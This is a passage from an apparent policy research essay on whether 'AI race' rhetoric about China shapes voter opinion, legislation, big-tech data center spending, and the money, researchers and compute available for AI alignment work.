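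The experiment is weaker evidence about race rhetoric than it first appears. Even the comparison group read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment shows that one more article urging Americans to stay ahead has little further effect, not what happens when people first hear about a race. In addition, the statements were about military spending and cooperation, not safety rules for companies.

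In March 2026, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation" or strict rules that could let a country like China take the lead in AI. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% and strict rules for 33%, while 23% were not sure.

The pollster Change Research put a similar choice to 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though they were less supportive than Democrats and independents. The article gives neither the exact percentages nor the full question, so readers cannot judge from it how the wording affected the result. An earlier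 Change Research poll of 2,299 voters, in March 2025, found majorities for keeping America's lead and for slowing China down. Voters seem to want both the lead and stricter rules, but most favor the rules when asked to choose between them.

Support for regulation looks higher in polls that don't mention China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% think it has done too much. Mentioning China might explain Napolitan's lower figure of 43%, but the two pollsters asked different questions of different people. The Annenberg poll also found that 52% want the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead, which is somewhat encouraging for advocates of preemption.

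The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, tried eight versions of a question about federal oversight on 1,007 likely voters. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority*, found support ranging from 59% to 78%. The least popular version was about testing the most capable models for national security reasons. An advocacy group has an interest in a high number, but the 19-point range shows how much wording can change the result without reversing it.

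In the largest of these studies, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment instead of a single loaded question. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. The survey covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied at either the national or the international level. Every respondent compared nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and war.

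Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the gap for either of the other features. Both proposals had the same purpose in roughly 43% of the pairs, which implies that people picked safety about 60% of the time when the purposes differed. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, and in China the preference was too weak to be statistically clear. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

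None of the proposals mentioned China or a race. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore show what people want before anyone tells them that a rival might benefit, and the Napolitan and Change Research polls suggest that many keep that view afterward. Nobody has yet tested the effect directly by randomly assigning people to two groups and mentioning China to only one. The polls also cannot rule out that campaigns like the American Edge Project's change some minds, because a single survey question does not reproduce the effect of months of advertising.

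The advertising has not made AI itself popular. In a July 2025 Napolitan News Service poll, 48% of voters said programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 28% said they were bad. By March 2026, both figures were 39%.

### Persuading legislators and defending decisions

Legislators may respond to race rhetoric even if voters mostly do not. AI was rarely a headline issue in the November 2026 midterms, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Legislators who opposed popular AI rules could therefore expect few voters to punish them, and could give more weight to donors, colleagues and witnesses.

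Those witnesses often talk about China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives frequently appealed to rivalry between nations. Several senators then adopted the witnesses' link between unrestricted AI development and American values. Rijul Gupta, who ran DeepMedia AI, made a different argument about China, cautioning senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". The two arguments are in tension, because if China regulates AI so heavily that Americans should avoid its example, American rules are less likely to give China the lead.

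In March 2026, executives and members of Congress met at the Hill and Valley Forum, a Washington conference for the technology industry and politicians. Fortune (2026) reported that they agreed the AI race was an existential battle and that China came up in nearly every session. Their agreement does not show whether either group persuaded the other. Republicans like Cruz often oppose business regulation even in industries with no Chinese rival, so the race may have given them a new argument for a position they already held.

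Rhetoric can also matter without persuading anyone, if it helps officials defend decisions they have already made. For example, the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. A week later, David Sacks wrote that R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO", which he said had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". R1 cannot have caused the repeal, which the party had promised six months earlier, but it gave Sacks a better defense of it.

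Trump's later policy also changed more than his rhetoric did. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes it as a sharp break with his earlier approach. In September he was again calling for Washington to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, notes that this position contrasted even with Xi Jinping's. Trump spoke of beating China throughout, so the race alone cannot explain why he asked for reviews in June and resisted further steps three months later.

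Congress's failure to pass a safety law is weak evidence for the critics, too, because Congress often fails to pass popular laws. It failed for years to agree on a general privacy law. Zuckerberg had raised China in that debate as well, but the main disputes were over whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals could sue companies. The Great American AI Act met the same dispute over state laws within hours of its release.

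## Whether race rhetoric drives spending on chips and data centers

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect their 2026 capital expenditure to total between $720 billion and $740 billion, almost five times what they spent in 2023. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for these four companies now means mainly data centers and their equipment. Critics say that race rhetoric helps justify this build-out. The rhetoric has probably influenced some public spending and some permits, but these are small compared with the companies' own budgets, which have other explanations.

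### How much the companies spend

The table gives capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the companies' financial reports, with Microsoft's quarters added up by calendar year because its financial year ends in June. Fitzgerald (2026) compiled the third-quarter results and the guidance in *Follow the CAPEX*. The Microsoft figure for that quarter is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

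| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 131 | 78.7 | About 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | About 45 | About 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Total | About 154 | About 250 | About 410 | Over 210 | 720–740 |

The companies do not all count leases the same way. In a finance lease, a company rents an asset on terms so close to a purchase that accountants treat it as one. Meta (2026) includes its principal payments on such leases, which made up $2.5 billion of its $72.2 billion in spending in 2025. Microsoft's figures also include finance leases, as does Fitzgerald's third-quarter figure for Amazon. Amazon's annual figures and all of Alphabet's count only purchases.

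None of these figures includes everything the companies have promised to pay. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, notes that some of the commitments run past 2031. Meta is funding only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings once they are finished.

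The totals overstate spending on AI because they include other investments. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter figure, and much of the rest goes to warehouses and delivery. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the growth in budgets to higher component prices, so a doubled budget buys less than twice as much compute.

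Guidance rose from a little over $640 billion in January to as much as $745 billion in July. It fell slightly in October, when Microsoft cut its estimate by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports that Meta raised the lower end of its range at about the same time. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves at least $205 billion for the last quarter.

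Forecasts for 2027 differ mostly because they cover different companies. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a total of a trillion dollars. Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects $1.2 trillion across the industry, up from $790 billion in 2026 and $404 billion in 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The research firm TrendForce adds Oracle and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) and forecasts more than $1.5 trillion (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

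### Customers, compute and rivals

The companies say they are spending because customers want more computing power than they can supply. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its profit margin widened to 36.2%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Race rhetoric is a poor explanation for this revenue, since a bank, for example, rents servers from Google because it has a use for them.

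Order backlogs (contracts signed but not yet paid for) also show strong demand. At the end of 2025, Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion, Amazon $244 billion and Google Cloud $240 billion. But about 45% of Microsoft's backlog came from OpenAI, which was losing money and needed new investment to pay its bills. Some of the demand that justifies the data centers is therefore funded by investors who are betting on AI.

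Customer demand explains less of Meta's spending. Meta earned almost 98% of its 2025 revenue from advertising and has no cloud business on the scale of the other three, yet it expects to spend nearly twice as much in 2026 as in 2025. It attributed the planned growth to its core business and to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its most advanced models. In October it told investors that its new model, Muse, was very expensive to run but would become profitable once costs fell and revenue grew. Meta is spending ahead of customer demand because it believes more compute will give it better models, which will eventually be profitable.

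That belief alone does not explain the hurry. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that someone who owned the world's only AI company and knew AI would be as important as the internet would build slowly. A monopolist would wait for some revenue, see how well liquid cooling worked, and put new power plants and data centers in the best places. It would not commit to several years of construction at once, because changes in models and chips could make its designs obsolete. A monopolist that expected faster progress would have more reason to wait.

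Sequoia attributes the speed of the build-out to competition among Microsoft, Amazon and Google over cloud computing, a market it puts at $250 billion. When Microsoft announces more data centers, Amazon has a reason to build more too, and Microsoft then has to respond. Shortages add to the pressure, because a company that waits to buy land, power and labor may lose them to a competitor. The largest companies may even gain by building too much, since smaller rivals cannot survive the losses if demand disappoints. Sequoia invests in startups, which benefit from cheap computing, and it welcomes the build-out as a subsidy for them, but its argument about competition does not depend on whether the build-out is a good thing.

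Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, gave investors the same reasoning in July 2024, when he said that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Let p be the chance that demand arrives within a year, L the business a company would lose by not being ready, and W what it would waste by building a year too early. Building now is worthwhile if pL > (1 − p)W, which simplifies to

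p > W/(W + L).

Alphabet's accounts allow a rough estimate of W, the cost of leaving new capacity idle. About 65% of its technical spending goes to servers and network equipment with a useful life of six years, and the rest goes to data centers that last seven to 40 years. If the buildings last 20 years on average, leaving $100 billion of new capacity idle for a year wastes about $13 billion, plus the cost of financing it. If being late would cost a company $50 billion in business, it should build when it sees at least a 21% chance of demand. A monopolist whose customers had nowhere else to go might lose only $5 billion by being late, so it should build only when the chance is at least 72%. If servers last three years instead of six, these thresholds rise to 32% and 82%, but competition still affects them more than server life does.

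Talk about China barely changes cloud companies' decisions about spending on chips and data centers. An American company that cannot get servers from Microsoft will probably go to Amazon or Google, not to Alibaba. Even Airbnb, which relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, can run that model in an American data center. Chinese competition is a bigger threat to companies that sell access to models than to companies that rent out servers.

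#### How quickly models lose their customers

AI developers can lose revenue quickly when rivals release newer models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models by changing one line of text. After its launch period, a typical frontier version lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, even though the model itself had not changed. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models took most of the rest. Price cuts had almost no effect.

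A developer therefore has to keep releasing models to hold its market share. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a company that stopped improving while everyone else continued would lose share at 2.07 log points a year, or about 87%. If all the developers of closed models stopped together, each would still lose share to open-weight models at 0.53 log points a year, or about 41%. By this estimate, open models account for roughly a quarter of the pressure. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this gives a rough idea of how much of the pressure comes from China, though some open models are American and OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than large companies do.

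Political rivalry with China poorly explains the overall spending figures. TrendForce puts the 2026 capital expenditure of its nine companies at $957 billion. If four of the American companies spend about $730 billion, Oracle and the four Chinese companies together spend some $230 billion. American companies that only wanted to match Chinese spending could have stopped building long ago. They may instead want a large lead over China, but competition with one another is reason enough to spend this much.

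### What executives tell investors and governments

If fear of losing to China were a main reason for the spending, executives would probably mention it to investors. In the remarks Fitzgerald quotes from the third-quarter 2026 results, they talked about other things. Jassy called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said that customers who buy AI services also buy more storage and ordinary computing. Alphabet's finance chief discussed the useful life of servers. Fitzgerald also counted mentions of superintelligence and found none from Amazon or Google.

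In Meta's announcement of its annual results for 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors he looked forward to "advancing personal superintelligence for people around the world". But the announcement names no foreign rival and mentions geopolitical events only as a risk to Meta's business.

Companies talk about China more to governments than to investors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in a January 2025 essay, published about two weeks before Trump's inauguration, that the company would invest about $80 billion in AI data centers during its financial year. He placed the investment in a contest with China over whose AI the rest of the world would use, and asked Washington to promote American exports and avoid heavy regulation. Later that month, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, explained the same budget to investors by saying that the company still had too little AI capacity to meet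 demand.

OpenAI made a larger request in an October 2025 letter to the White House science office. The company warned of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in the previous year, compared with 51 in the United States. It urged the United States to build 100 gigawatts a year and asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and parts for the electricity grid.

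The contrast suggests that companies cite China mostly to persuade governments. Executives may still privately take the Chinese threat seriously, because people usually give each audience the reasons it cares about, such as returns for investors and national security for officials. Statements to investors are somewhat better evidence of a company's motives, since executives who mislead shareholders about their spending can face lawsuits. Even so, an executive who feared being overtaken by a rival would be reluctant to tell shareholders.

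### How race rhetoric could add to the spending

#### Public money

Governments can add to the build-out directly by buying AI or paying for chip factories. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category that is broader than AI and consists mostly of drones and other vehicles. In the summer of 2025, it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion over five years to help companies build and modernize chip factories in the United States, slightly more than the 2021 commission on AI had proposed.

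A generous estimate of this public money for 2026 adds the whole $13.4 billion to a fifth of the CHIPS grants:

$13.4 billion + $7.8 billion = $21.2 billion.

That is about 2.9% of the $730 billion that the four companies plan to spend, or what they spend in eleven days. The true share is smaller because the total includes money for drones, and the subsidized factories also make chips for cars and phones. Race rhetoric also doesn't explain all of this spending. Congress passed the CHIPS Act after a chip shortage had stopped car production lines, and armies would want drones after the war in Ukraine even without race rhetoric about AI.

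Tax rules may help the companies about as much. In July 2025 Congress let businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. The total deduction stays the same, but the company gets the tax savings sooner. At a 21% tax rate and an 8% interest rate, this is worth about 3% of the equipment's price. If 65% of the four companies' spending qualified, the benefit would be roughly $12 billion in 2026. But the rule covers tractors as well as servers, and Republicans had wanted it for years, so talk of an AI race had little to do with it.

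#### Permits and federal land

Race rhetoric is more closely connected with permits. On the day the White House released "Winning the Race", Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of power or cost at least $500 million. In the same order, he told agencies to make federal land available. The Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. President Biden had also appealed to American leadership in AI when he ordered agencies in January 2025 to lease federal land for AI data centers.

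Faster permits mainly change when a company spends its money. If a $10 billion data center opens in 2027 instead of 2028, spending rises in the earlier year and falls in the later one. Total spending grows only if the delay would have made the company cancel the project, build it abroad or scale it down. The federal government also controls only part of the process, because most data centers stand on private land and need local approval and a connection from an electricity company. Federal permits cannot remove the supplier delays that lowered Microsoft's guidance in October.

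#### Stargate

Stargate is the most famous data center project to be presented as part of a national contest. Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank. The companies said they would invest $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately, to secure American leadership in AI. Trump named China as a competitor and promised to use emergency declarations to help the project.

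The $500 billion, spread evenly over four years, is $125 billion a year, about a sixth of what the four large companies plan to spend in 2026. The money was private, and the partners had not raised all of it. The White House provided publicity and promised easier permits.

Stargate also began before the ceremony. In March 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a supercomputer of that name that might cost $100 billion, and builders were already working on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, by the time of the ceremony. The president's backing therefore did not start the project, but it may have made it larger by assuring lenders and partners that the government would not obstruct it. By September 2025 the partners had planned sites with nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and put the investment at more than $400 billion over three years. Nobody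 outside the negotiations can say how much smaller these numbers would have been without political backing.

#### Investors

For most of the boom, the largest companies paid for data centers from their own profits and needed little new money from investors, but this has changed. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 121% of the cash its business generated, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes that quarter. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. Amazon and Meta also spent more cash than they brought in. Over the past twelve months, the four companies together had $62 billion of free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion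 a year earlier.

The companies therefore depend more on what investors believe than they did in 2023. If race rhetoric persuaded investors that the United States must not let the build-out fail, investors might finance projects they would otherwise refuse. Alphabet's June share sale alone was four times the generous estimate of a year's public money, so even a modest effect on investors could move more money than the government spends directly.

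However, investors seem to be reacting to ordinary business news rather than patriotism. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% after its October results, which wiped out over $280 billion of its value. Analysts blamed slow growth in its search business and the cost of the build-out. The technology analyst Luke Lango wrote that investors were punishing Alphabet for using shareholders' money instead of its own cash. A week earlier, Meta's shares had risen by more than 5% because its revenue beat expectations.

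A few investors act on ideas about the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund is the clearest example, but its $1.5 billion or so is about 0.2% of what the four companies will spend in 2026. Belief that the government would rescue a failing AI company could matter more. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for data centers. After public criticism, Altman said that OpenAI did not want such guarantees, and David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Lenders may still suspect that a government that calls AI a race it must win would not let a leading company collapse, but nobody has measured whether this suspicion lowers the interest they charge.

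#### Local consent

Data centers also depend on the acceptance of people who live near them. The Common Dreams opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) argues that the government and large technology companies use fear of China to win over Americans who criticize the build-out. The American Edge Project's claim that Chinese propaganda was aimed at stopping data centers fits this description.

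Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American data center projects that residents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. If appeals to the AI race had kept even a third of that investment on track, the effect would have been about as large as a year of direct public funding. But the count shows that many residents were not persuaded. Opponents usually complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and appeals to competition with China don't address these concerns. A county that approves a data center may do so for the tax revenue. No study has compared how residents vote on the same project with and without an appeal to national competition, although the experiment would be easy to run.

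### What happened after DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 tested both explanations. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models but appeared to need far less compute. On January 27, Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for its products.

The companies did not cut their spending. Zhang and colleagues cite a Bloomberg column from February 7, eleven days after the crash, that put the four companies' planned spending for 2025 at about $325 billion. They spent about $410 billion and are on course to spend far more in 2026. The investors who sold Nvidia's shares had expected the need for compute to fall, but it rose.

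#### Rhetoric and infrastructure that justify each other

In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) explain why DeepSeek's R1, a more efficient model, led to calls for more data centers. They compared what four groups wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release: the US government, Chinese state media, users of the American site Reddit, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to sell legally in China.

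The four groups responded differently to the same chip. American officials treated it as a loophole in the export controls, and a House committee accused Nvidia of designing its chips to get around them. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that such controls could hold back Chinese AI. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu celebrated R1 but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Both governments spoke of a national contest, while much of the public discussion was about money and engineering.

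Liu and Widder call the process behind this "discursive-material articulation". Officials use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then point to these as proof that there is a race, which justifies more of the same. Liu and Widder's clearest example is export controls, which led Nvidia to make a weaker chip. A Chinese laboratory did well with it, and American officials took the result as a reason for stricter controls.

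Liu and Widder find a similar circle in data centers. Before R1, investors, grid planners and officials all assumed that better AI would always need much more compute. That assumption led to spending on data centers, which then seemed to confirm it. R1 could have broken the circle, but according to Liu and Widder, American officials treated efficient Chinese models as another reason for the United States to produce more energy and build faster.

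This is good evidence about how officials argue. If they call for more American data centers in response to a strong Chinese model whether it uses a lot of compute or a little, then the amount of compute does not drive their argument. But Liu and Widder studied texts rather than budgets. Officials' reasons matter directly for export controls, which are government policy. A private company does not need a politician's permission to order chips, and the four companies had other reasons to order them.

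#### Cheaper AI and higher demand

The rival explanation is that efficiency made AI cheaper, so customers used much more of it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave this explanation as Nvidia's shares were falling, writing that the "Jevons paradox" had struck again. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power was worth using for more purposes.

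The paradox holds only if demand responds strongly enough to price, a response economists call the elasticity of demand, ε. If usage is proportional to the price raised to the power −ε, total spending is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 − ε, so a lower price raises spending only when ε is greater than 1. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 70% a year. Such a fall would raise usage by 83% and cut spending by 45% if the elasticity were 0.5, but it would raise usage sixfold and spending by 83% if the elasticity were 1.5.

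Actual sales look more like the second case. In the figures Zhang and colleagues use, OpenAI's revenue grew about threefold a year and Anthropic's about four and a half times while prices were falling. On OpenRouter, weekly usage rose from 12 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Some of the growth would have happened at constant prices, because the models also improved and programmers began to use AI agents that consume far more tokens, so these figures do not give a clean estimate of the elasticity.

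Cheaper AI explains the companies' behavior after R1 better than race rhetoric does, since it accounts for the revenue as well as the spending. It explains the first weeks less well, because in February 2025 the companies could not know that demand would grow so quickly, yet they kept building. Competition explains why they did. If Microsoft had paused to see whether R1 would reduce the need for compute while Amazon kept building, Microsoft would have risked having too few servers when customers arrived.

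Both explanations could also be true, but of different people. Officials may have supported data centers because they saw R1 as a Chinese victory, while executives built them because they expected more customers. In that case the rhetoric affected policy, but spending would have risen without it. Better evidence that rhetoric drives spending would be a company that kept building after customers stopped coming, and cited China while doing so. None of the four was in that position in 2026. Meta comes closest because its AI products do not yet cover their costs, but it tells investors that they soon will.

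### Whether competition makes companies invest too much

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, with rivals' strategies held fixed, companies invest too little in improving AI models. Critics often assume instead that a race must waste money.

Their reasoning compares two effects that a company ignores when it improves a model. The company takes customers from its rivals, and because part of its gain is their lost profit, the improvement looks more valuable to the company than it is to society. Customers also get a better model without paying for its full benefit, which has the opposite effect. Companies invest too much if the rivals' loss is larger than the benefit customers don't pay for, and too little if it is smaller.

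In the simplest version of the model, where companies set the most profitable price for what they sell today, the ratio of the rivals' loss to the customers' free benefit depends only on market shares. Let s be the company's own share and s₀ the share of the open and smaller models outside the main competition. The ratio is

(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s).

Zhang and colleagues put s₀ at 0.19 and s at 0.27, which gives a ratio of 0.54/0.73, or 0.74. Rivals lose 74 cents for every dollar of benefit that customers get for free. Society would therefore value a small improvement 17% more than the company does. Other assumptions about prices and profit margins give ratios between 0.15 and 0.89. The ratio passes 1, which would mean too much investment, only if customers are more sensitive to price than in any of the estimates.

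The result concerns models, so it does not show whether companies are building too many data centers. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how quickly chips and buildings lose their value. The customers they study are software developers who can switch models easily, and a company that has built its systems around one model behaves differently. They also hold rivals' strategies fixed, whereas Sequoia's argument is about rivals who respond to each other's investments. They reach the same conclusion in an appendix, using a simple game in which companies respond to one another, but the kind of stable solution they examine exists only for some costs of releasing a model.

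The comparison also counts only the effects on companies and their customers, so it omits higher electricity bills for a data center's neighbors, pollution, and the chance that a more capable model causes a disaster. Because the margin is 17%, harm to outsiders worth more than about a sixth of what the company gains from an improvement would reverse the conclusion. Someone who thinks advanced AI is reasonably safe can read the estimate as an argument for investing more, but accepting even a fraction of the danger in Gan's model gives good reason to think that companies already invest too much in making models more capable.

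## Whether competition draws money and effort away from alignment

An AI race harms alignment research only if it takes resources away from that research. *A Race to Extinction*, an essay published in Harvard International Review soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, warns that the "mere perception" of an arms race could push companies and governments to cut corners and neglect safety research. The essay compares AI to the missile gap of the late 1950s, when American officials built more missiles because they wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead.

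Competition could take money, researchers, or computing time away from alignment, or shorten the time developers spend testing a model before release. Alignment spending and staffing have grown quickly, though both are still tiny next to the industry's budgets. The evidence of loss is strongest for testing time, where the competing developers were mostly American.

### Money

The most useful recent list of donors is the mid-2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*, which covers 11 grantmakers. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Many of the numbers are guesses. For example, the 2026 figure for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy doubles the growth it reported for the first half of the year.

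Company spending is much harder to estimate. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on a small wiki, estimates the leading developers' 2025 spending at $400 million to $700 million. It also puts donors' spending at $150 million to $250 million, less than half of what the bulletin found, so its other figures deserve caution too.

| Who spends | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figure counts |
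|---|---|---|---|
| 11 grantmakers | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion | Grants for AI safety, including policy and training; some money appears twice |
| Leading AI developers | $400–700 million | No estimate | Study of models' inner workings, training on human feedback, safety tests |
| Governments | $100–200 million | No estimate | Standards, testing institutes, military work |
| Universities | $50–100 million | No estimate | Theory, robustness, fairness |
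| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | About $410 billion | $720–740 billion | All capital expenditure, including warehouses |

With the bulletin's figure for donors, the 2025 total for safety is $1.1 billion to $1.55 billion. That is 0.3% to 0.4% of what the four technology companies spent on long-lived assets. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that $10 million to $50 million was spent on reducing AI risk in 2020. The 2025 total is at least 22 times that amount.

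Not all of the money pays for alignment. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot follow instructions, so companies would pay for much of it even if they had no interest in safety. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025, and the bulletin expects it to give $250 million in 2026, including money for biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

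The gap between the two kinds of spending does not show that data centers took money from alignment. If Microsoft canceled a $10 billion data center, it would keep the money, return it to shareholders or borrow less. None of it would automatically go to alignment researchers. The boom has probably increased donations, since the OpenAI Foundation can give away more when its stake in OpenAI is worth more. That stake may also make the foundation slow to fund OpenAI's critics. The grantmakers expect to more than triple their giving in 2026, while the four companies' capital expenditure will grow by roughly 80%. Grants would rise from about $1.35 to about $2.45 for every $1,000 of that expenditure.

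Governments and companies have also announced new programs. *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* (Klein, 2026) counts more than $200 million in new funding for alignment and safety research in the first quarter of 2026. Klein writes for a company that wants researchers to apply for grants, and announced funding often takes years to arrive. Still, it is hard to find a period in the race when total alignment funding fell.

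### Researchers

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. It puts the number in policy, education and other nontechnical safety work at 500, up from 100. A commenter objected that the count included Google DeepMind but left out safety and governance staff at other frontier companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The true number is therefore probably higher.

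Published safety research has grown faster than staff. Safety papers made up 1.0% of the papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2022 and 8.3% in 2026, according to an automated count of titles and abstracts. Most of the recent safety papers came from researchers with no visible tie to a safety organization or funder. Because a paper may take a week or a year, the count is a better measure of how widely interest has spread than of total effort.

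*AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, a blog post by a contractor who tried to map the whole field in spring 2026, explains that every headcount is uncertain because some people appear on the staff lists of several organizations and contractors appear on none. The company Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion and employs perhaps 50 people, but it has published almost nothing that would let anyone check whether all of its work is safety, as its name suggests. Counting its money as alignment spending would roughly triple the 2025 total.

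The contractor was also surprised to find that xAI and DeepSeek "basically don't have safety teams". Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete in the same market but have large ones, so competition alone cannot determine how many alignment researchers a company hires. The beliefs of its founders probably matter as much.

*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls technical talent the bottleneck for alignment. Few organizations outside the leading companies and some academic groups can do difficult alignment work quickly, and MATS, a well-known training program, has supported only several hundred people since 2021. If people are scarcer than money, companies can hurt the field by outbidding alignment groups for researchers. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million, which no charity could match.

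Nobody seems to have counted how many alignment researchers have moved to capability work, meaning work that makes models more powerful. Departures from safety teams are a poor measure of this because researchers who leave may continue alignment work elsewhere. Jan Leike, for example, resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024 and joined Anthropic to do similar work.

### Computing time

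Alignment researchers need compute to train experimental models, examine how they work and run other models as monitors, so larger data centers can help them if they get to use the machines. A company can decide fairly freely how much compute to give them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that it treats its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic added that demand has usually exceeded supply, so computing time used for alignment is unavailable to customers or other researchers.

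Gan's model of this choice starts with 50% of a company's compute going to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. The 5% is an assumption rather than a measurement. In the model, the company's compute doubles every six months, so the amount used for safety research also doubles if its share stays at 5%.

Whether this growth helps depends on what drives progress in alignment. Gan assumes that the speed of safety learning depends on the share of compute spent on safety, not the amount. Under that assumption, a company that holds its share at 5% learns about safety at a steady pace while its models improve increasingly fast. If the amount mattered instead, the same company would learn faster every month. There is little evidence on which assumption is right.

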